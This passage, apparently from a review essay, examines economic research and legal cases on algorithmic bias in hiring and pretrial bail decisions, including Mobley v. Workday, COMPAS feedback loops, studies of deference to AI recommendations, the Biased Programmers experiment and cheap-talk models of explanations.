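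A company that replaces its managers' judgement with one algorithm creates the common policy that was missing in the Wal-Mart lawsuit. Suppose managers at one chain deprive women of ten promotions in every hundred, while software at another deprives them of five. The second chain treats women better, but its employees would find it easier to sue as a group. Their lawyers could also examine the software's records, whereas a manager may have left none.

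Cowgill and Tucker overstate the ruling's effect when they say it created "higher liability standards" for machines. *Dukes* concerned who may sue together, and a woman with a claim against one biased manager could still sue alone. But few people will pay for a lawsuit over one lost promotion, so the ability to sue as a group matters a great deal.

Their best evidence that such fears affect firms is a study by Amalia Miller and Tucker, which found that hospitals were a third less likely to adopt electronic medical records after states made it easier to use such records in court. But Cowgill and Tucker also cite research finding that electronic records either reduced malpractice claims or had no effect on them. The hospitals may therefore have avoided a useful technology because they overestimated the legal risk.

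*Mobley v. Workday* is the closest test so far of Cowgill and Tucker's prediction about algorithms. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, saying that employers using its screening tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge in California gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to bring age discrimination claims together. She treated Workday's system for scoring and ranking applicants as a common policy, much as they would have expected.

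But the judge did not apply the standard from *Dukes*. Federal age discrimination law uses "collective actions", which people have to opt into. At the preliminary stage, plaintiffs need only make a substantial allegation that they are in a similar position, and Workday can later ask the court to break up the group. A class action over sex or race discrimination would have to meet the stricter test that the women in *Dukes* failed. The judge also did not decide whether Workday's software discriminates.

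The Workday case adds a risk that the essay does not consider. Wal-Mart's managers worked for one company, but Workday's software serves many employers, so a lawsuit against Workday can bring together people whom unrelated firms rejected. That would be almost impossible if each firm had relied on its own recruiters.

### Regulating outcomes or methods

Cowgill and Tucker want regulators to judge algorithms by their outcomes, and they compare this with pollution policy. A government can require every power station to install a particular filter, or it can tax carbon and let each firm choose how to cut emissions. Requiring employers to remove sex from their hiring models is like requiring the filter. Economists generally prefer the tax, because the cheapest way to reduce pollution varies between firms and a firm that must use a particular filter has little reason to invent a better one.

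Removing a variable can also backfire. Cowgill and Tucker cite research by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr on laws that bar employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Employers who could no longer see the records discriminated more by race, apparently because they used race to guess who had a criminal record.

A model sometimes needs data on a sensitive variable to avoid relying on it indirectly. Suppose the men in a firm's records have more education than the women, and also got better results because supervisors favoured them. A model without data on sex will attribute some of the benefit of being male to education. Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor suggest including sex when estimating how much education matters, then giving every new applicant the same value for sex. A ban on using the variable would prevent this correction.

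The pollution analogy is imperfect because carbon is much easier to measure than bias. Neither the four-fifths rule nor Becker's test captures all bias, and neither can detect a skewed advertisement because both look only at what happens after people apply. Suppose the careers website reached 100 men and 50 women, all of them applied for a job, and the employer hired 10 of the men and 5 of the women. The selection rates would be equal, but they would not account for the women who never saw the advertisement.

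### Publication and private inspection

Cowgill and Tucker also classify mandatory transparency as input regulation, and they think its drawbacks are easy to underestimate. Applicants who know which words raise their score can add them to their résumés, and those with better advice will do so first. Competitors can copy a disclosed algorithm that was expensive to develop, which makes firms less willing to invest in one. Published algorithms can also help firms collude. A company might suspect a rival of bluffing when it volunteers information about its pricing, but it can believe a disclosure that the law requires to be truthful.

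These arguments apply mostly to publishing an algorithm, and less to letting a regulator or court inspect it in private. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, argue that firms should have to keep their training data and other records for such inspections. An investigator could then change one detail of an application and see whether the decision changed, which is impossible with a recruiter's memory. They warn that without such a requirement, algorithms could make discrimination harder to detect than it is now.

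Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues formalize the argument in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (2020). Let θ be an applicant's expected performance and ψ the weight society gives to that applicant's group. If places are limited, the best rule selects the applicants with the highest ψ × θ. Suppose the weight is 1 for an advantaged group and 1.25 for a disadvantaged one. If the advantaged group's cutoff is a 70% chance of success, the other group's should be 56%, since 1.25 × 56% = 70%. Weighting the groups differently changes the cutoffs, but it is no reason to make the predictions less accurate.

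That result applies when the decision-maker shares society's goals. Rambachan and colleagues also consider firms that may be prejudiced. When people make the decisions, letting them consider more information improves their predictions but also gives prejudiced recruiters more excuses to reject applicants. When firms use algorithms and disclose their data, training method and decision rule, the regulator can see which information predicts performance. It can then allow all of that information and require firms in the same position to make the same choices, which eliminates discrimination in the model.

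The result depends on strong assumptions. Firms and society must agree on what counts as good performance, an assumption Kasy disputes. The two groups must also perform equally well on average when their observable characteristics are the same. The model still shows clearly where Rambachan and colleagues disagree with Cowgill and Tucker. Both would let algorithms use sensitive variables, but Rambachan and colleagues would require full disclosure in exchange. Private inspection would remove much of the risk of copying and collusion, but it would not stop a firm from returning to human recruiters to avoid inspection, the response Cowgill and Tucker fear most.

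Gans (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, takes up the idea of different cutoffs and argues that regulators should focus on how firms use predictions. He criticises rules that require an algorithm to have the same error rate for each group. For example, a firm with error rates of 10% and 20% could comply by raising both to 25%, which would leave both groups worse off. Gans would keep the more accurate algorithm and have firms state and justify their cutoffs openly. He says this approach improves accuracy by 5% to 30%, but cites no source for the range. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 is also an obstacle in American hiring, because it forbids employers to use different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests.

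Current laws mostly regulate methods. New York City's audit law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit of selection rates by sex and race, but sets no rate that a tool must achieve. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required reasonable care to prevent discrimination, along with risk management and impact assessments; legislators later postponed its start to June 2026. The EU AI Act sets rules on data quality, documentation and human oversight for hiring software. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and those for hiring tools now start in December 2027. None of the three requires an employer to compare its software with the recruiters it replaces.

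## Bail courts and AI programmers: the research agenda tested

If the law does not make employers compare their software with the recruiters it replaces, researchers have to do it. Cowgill and Tucker wrote partly to encourage other economists to do this work, and they leave five broad questions open. Does an algorithm improve real decisions? How large are the feedback loops that predictions create? Which source of bias does the most damage? When can a firm safely train an algorithm on biased records? And does it help to explain an algorithm's advice to the person who receives it?

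Cowgill and Tucker would like to answer these questions with field experiments like Cowgill's, which randomly assign cases to the new method or the old one. Researchers don't need to see any code. The comparison also isolates feedback, because if people with a bad score do worse than similar people whom nobody scored, the score itself caused the harm. Experiments also show whose results changed. Without one, a firm that hires 50 people its algorithm recommended doesn't know how many its recruiters would have hired anyway.

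Some reformers want an "FDA for algorithms", named after the US agency that approves medicines. Cowgill and Tucker point out that the FDA relies on randomised trials and can approve drugs without anyone knowing exactly how they work. They add that few of these reformers say how trials of software would work. This question is hard because a trial's result depends on what the software replaces, and the vendor might retrain the software a month after approval.

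Experiments with people's jobs and liberty also raise ethical problems, which Cowgill and Tucker acknowledge but mostly leave to others. A medical trial may help future patients who resemble its subjects, whereas a hiring trial may show that a firm should not have hired some of its current staff. A firm can limit the harm by hiring unconventional candidates alongside its usual ones, or by moving applicants to the better method as results come in. It can also present the algorithm's choice as advice, although the trial then measures the effect only on people who follow it. They add that failing to test a possible remedy is an ethical problem too. Their idea of adding extra candidates suits a firm without a fixed number of vacancies better than a bail court, where a defendant released for the experiment may harm a stranger.

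### Replacing judges and advising them

A bail judge decides, often in two or three minutes, whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Court records show what released defendants did, but not what detained defendants would have done, which is the problem of selective labels again. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) addressed it in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by using the almost random assignment of cases to judges, which means that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants.

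Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 12 commit a crime before trial. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 9 do. Researchers can use the algorithm to pick the ten riskiest of the 90 people the lenient judge released. All ten went free, so the records show whether they committed crimes. If six did, detaining those ten would have left 80 people released, as many as the strict judge released, and only six of them would have offended.

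Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. In their simulations, all categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and racial disparities narrowed.

Cowgill and Tucker, citing an earlier version, report that courts could jail 40.8% fewer minority defendants without increasing crime. That is close to the overall reduction of 42%, so the minority share of the jail population would hardly change. Minority defendants would gain mainly because courts would jail fewer people. For example, if the jailing rate fell from 30% to 18% in one group and from 20% to 12% in another, the gap would shrink from ten points to six, but the first group would still be one and a half times as likely to go to jail.

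An algorithm could therefore narrow the gap and still discriminate. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found that unwarranted disparity explained 77% of the racial gap in an algorithm's bail recommendations. This does not contradict the simulation, because they measured the algorithm against a fixed standard rather than against judges.

The simulation also assumes that courts do whatever the algorithm recommends. In practice, courts usually show judges a score and let them decide. Kentucky made such scores mandatory in 2011, and Megan Stevenson compared decisions before and after. Cowgill and Tucker report that most judges overruled the guidance. Release rates changed slightly at first, but the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime rose slightly. Stevenson concluded that the results should ease, but not eliminate, the worry that scores widen racial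 disparities.

Replacing judges with an algorithm is a different change from using it to advise them, and the effect of one is little guide to the effect of the other. Suppose a judge and an algorithm disagree about 20 defendants, and the algorithm is right about 12 of them.

| What the court does | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Follows the algorithm in all 20 cases | +4 |
| Lets the judge follow it in 10 cases chosen at random | +2 on average |
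| Lets the judge follow it only in the 12 cases where it is right | +12 |
| Lets the judge follow it only in the 8 cases where it is wrong | −8 |

Advice can therefore work much better than replacement if judges know when to ignore it. Evidence since 2023 suggests that few do. In one set of bail courts, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct, according to Courthouse News.

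Judges sometimes have good reason to override a risk score. In felony sentencing, judges who had risk scores were still lenient with young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. This partly explains why the scores did not reduce reoffending. But a judge may think that a 19-year-old deserves a second chance despite the risk, and an algorithm that predicts only reoffending cannot account for that.

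Courts have also run the kind of trial Cowgill and Tucker want. In the first randomised trial of a pretrial risk score, giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions or on what defendants did next. But scores do have an effect in some places. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared defendants booked just before and just after a court system adopted a score. Pretrial detention fell, apparently because more poor defendants were released without having to post money. Violent reoffending before trial did not increase, although non-violent reoffending may have risen slightly.

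### How a risk label can create risk

Judges in Broward County, Florida, also responded to scores, and Cowgill used their response to measure a feedback loop. The scores came from COMPAS, the software that ProPublica investigated. COMPAS calculates a continuous score, but the judges saw only whether a defendant's risk was low, medium or high. Two defendants with almost identical scores could therefore get different labels if a cut-off fell between them. Any sudden difference in what happened to them probably came from the label.

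Defendants just above a cut-off spent an extra one to four weeks in jail before trial. The extra detention was associated with a small increase in reoffending over the next two years, the outcome COMPAS was supposed to predict. Detention may have made these people more likely to commit crimes, for example by making them lose a job, or led the police to watch them more closely. The cut-offs affected black defendants more than white defendants.

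Rearrests then become data for the next algorithm. Suppose 30% of the people on each side of a cut-off would have reoffended if judges had treated them alike, but extra detention raises the figure to 32% for those just above it. A programmer who trains a new model on these records will find that people above the cut-off are riskier and attribute the difference to their characteristics rather than to their time in jail. Cowgill and Tucker note that many computer scientists have treated the Broward rearrests as a neutral measure of criminality. Some of these scientists' papers use the data to criticise COMPAS, even though COMPAS helped to produce it.

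In 2019 Cowgill and Tucker knew of no other study that had convincingly identified such a loop. The study shows that the loop exists, but the effect on reoffending was small and applies only to people near a cut-off. Cowgill and Tucker concede that nobody knows whether it would make much difference to a new algorithm. The CV that Cowgill posted in May 2026 does not list the study among his publications or papers under review.

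### How far people defer to algorithms

Critics often say that software makes biased decisions look scientific, so that people stop questioning them. Cowgill and Tucker reply that little research shows such deference. They cite psychologists' work on "algorithm aversion", people's reluctance to use algorithms that outperform human judgement.

In a footnote, the same essay reports contrary evidence from the résumé experiment. Recruiters who did not know the algorithm's opinion rejected about 30% of the candidates it had approved. When the company told recruiters which candidates the algorithm had approved, they accepted nearly all of them. This is a clear case of the deference that critics worry about. It did no harm there because the overlooked candidates turned out to be good, but recruiters who accept nearly all of an algorithm's good advice might also accept its bad advice.

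Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people, who screened résumés for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round they picked three of five candidates to interview. The candidates had similar qualifications, and their names and student societies indicated their race. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When simulated AI recommendations favoured one group, participants chose that group up to 90% of the time. They followed the bias whether it matched racial stereotypes or contradicted them.

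Some participants followed biased advice even though they thought it was poor. Wilson and colleagues also had some participants first take an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious associations. Taking the test first increased the selection of candidates who did not fit the job's stereotype by up to 13%.

The experiment probably overstates how easily biased advice sways recruiters. Because the candidates were about equally good, participants could follow the AI without choosing much weaker candidates, and they may have used it to break ties. A recruiter who sees that the AI has passed over a much stronger candidate may resist. Even so, the result is a serious problem for rules that rely on human oversight to catch bias. It also shows why a firm should test the whole process. Even-handed recruiters using a biased tool can produce biased shortlists, and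 an audit of the recruiters alone would not predict this.

Recruiters may defer to algorithms more than judges do because their mistakes have milder consequences for them. A recruiter who follows bad advice wastes an hour on an interview, whereas a judge who releases someone on a computer's advice may face a public outcry if that person kills somebody. None of these studies tests that explanation, and the judges in Broward County did respond to the labels.

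### Biased data or biased programmers

If people pass on an algorithm's bias, it matters where the bias comes from. Some critics blame unrepresentative data, and others blame programmers, most of whom are men. When Cowgill and Tucker wrote their essay, little research had compared these two explanations, but they mentioned an experiment that Cowgill was preparing with Fabrizio Dell'Acqua. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports the results.

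About 400 programmers each wrote an algorithm to predict people's scores on a maths test from the kind of information found on a job application. They then applied their algorithms to 20,000 new people, producing 8.2 million predictions. About 80% of the programmers were taking a university machine-learning course and did the task as graded homework. The rest were freelancers. The data came from an international survey of adult skills, so the researchers knew everyone's real score and did not have to rely on a supervisor's opinion.

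Some programmers received training data from a representative sample. The others received data on people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths, which biased the data against women. In their registered plan, also titled *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) call this a "dataset of convenience".

| Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed | None | Baseline |
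| Representative | None | Less bias, and programmers worked longer |
| Skewed | Reminder that the data might be biased | More accurate, but mainly through less random error |
| Skewed | Reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting the sample | Less bias among those who understood the guide, but most did not follow it, and the algorithms were worse than with the reminder alone |

Biased data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came from programmers working harder and responding more to incentives. Extra work presumably seems more worthwhile when the data are good.

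Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. But averaging a man's and a woman's predictions removed more error than averaging two men's, because two men tended to make similar errors. If two programmers' errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the averaged error is σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging therefore removes 10% of the variance when the correlation is 0.8 and 30% when it is 0.4.

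The finding about minority programmers is weak because only about 5% of the participants, some 20 people, were Black or Latino. The design also left out many of the choices through which a programmer's background might matter most. Although Cowgill and Tucker say that programmers may choose unrepresentative data or define the problem badly, the researchers had already chosen the data and told everyone what to predict. The results show that data matter more than programmers once someone has made those choices, but the experiment did not test who makes them well.

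Firms often cannot get representative data, so they also need to know when biased records are safe to use. Cowgill's model of inconsistent recruiters offers one answer, and another depends on what the algorithm is trained to predict. If a recruiter demands more of women than of men, the women hired will tend to outperform the men. An algorithm trained on these employees' performance, without the information the recruiter had, may predict that women perform better and so favour them. The more biased the recruiter, the more the algorithm favours women, provided that supervisors rate everyone fairly. If the algorithm is trained instead on the recruiter's hiring decisions, it can copy the bias.

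### Explanations as cheap talk

Cowgill and Tucker doubt that people will use algorithms better if the software explains its advice, though many computer scientists hope so. They draw on economic models of "cheap talk", in which one side has information and the other has to decide. The informed side can say anything without penalty, and the other side cannot verify it. In these models, how much the two sides can communicate depends on how closely their interests match, and better sentences or charts make no difference.

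A simple version of the model that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982 shows why. Suppose an applicant's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a software vendor knows the figure but the employer doesn't. The vendor earns more when the employer hires, so it wants the employer to estimate 10 points too high. If the employer believed exact scores, the vendor would inflate them, and the employer would soon stop believing them.

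The vendor can credibly report only whether the applicant is above or below 30. The employer then estimates 65 for the higher group and 15 for the lower one. For an applicant at exactly 30, the vendor would like an estimate of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to lie about anyone on either side of 30. If the vendor wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the employer could learn nothing from its report.

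Interests can diverge in other ways. A judge who wrongly frees a murderer faces different consequences than the executives who sold the software do, and employees may distrust a program if they think their employer bought it to replace them. Cowgill and Tucker therefore recommend that vendors share the cost of bad advice, for example through a contract that makes them pay when the advice fails. The software's users also have to know about the arrangement.

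Cowgill and Tucker cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors, in which people used models that worked identically but differed in how easy they were to understand. People could predict the output of the clearer models more easily, but they did not trust them more and were no better at noticing large mistakes. These results fit the cheap-talk argument, but they also fit the simpler explanation that people did not pay close enough attention.

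The argument is strongest for claims that nobody can check, but people can check some claims. If a lender tells an applicant that its software rejected them for missing three payments, the applicant can look at their payment record. An employer can also hire some of the people a vendor recommends and see how they do, which is one more reason to run field experiments.

Cowgill and Tucker argue that a qualification helps employers choose only if it is hard for weak candidates to get. They say sophisticated vocabulary on a résumé, for example, may be too easy to copy. Software that can write a polished application for anyone makes the problem worse. Cowgill returned to cheap talk with Nataliya Langburd Wright and Pablo Hernández-Lagos in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (2025), which covers entrepreneurship as well as hiring. If good writing no longer distinguishes candidates, employers may rely more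 on degrees and famous former employers. That would hurt the kind of programmer the algorithm in Cowgill's experiment was good at finding.
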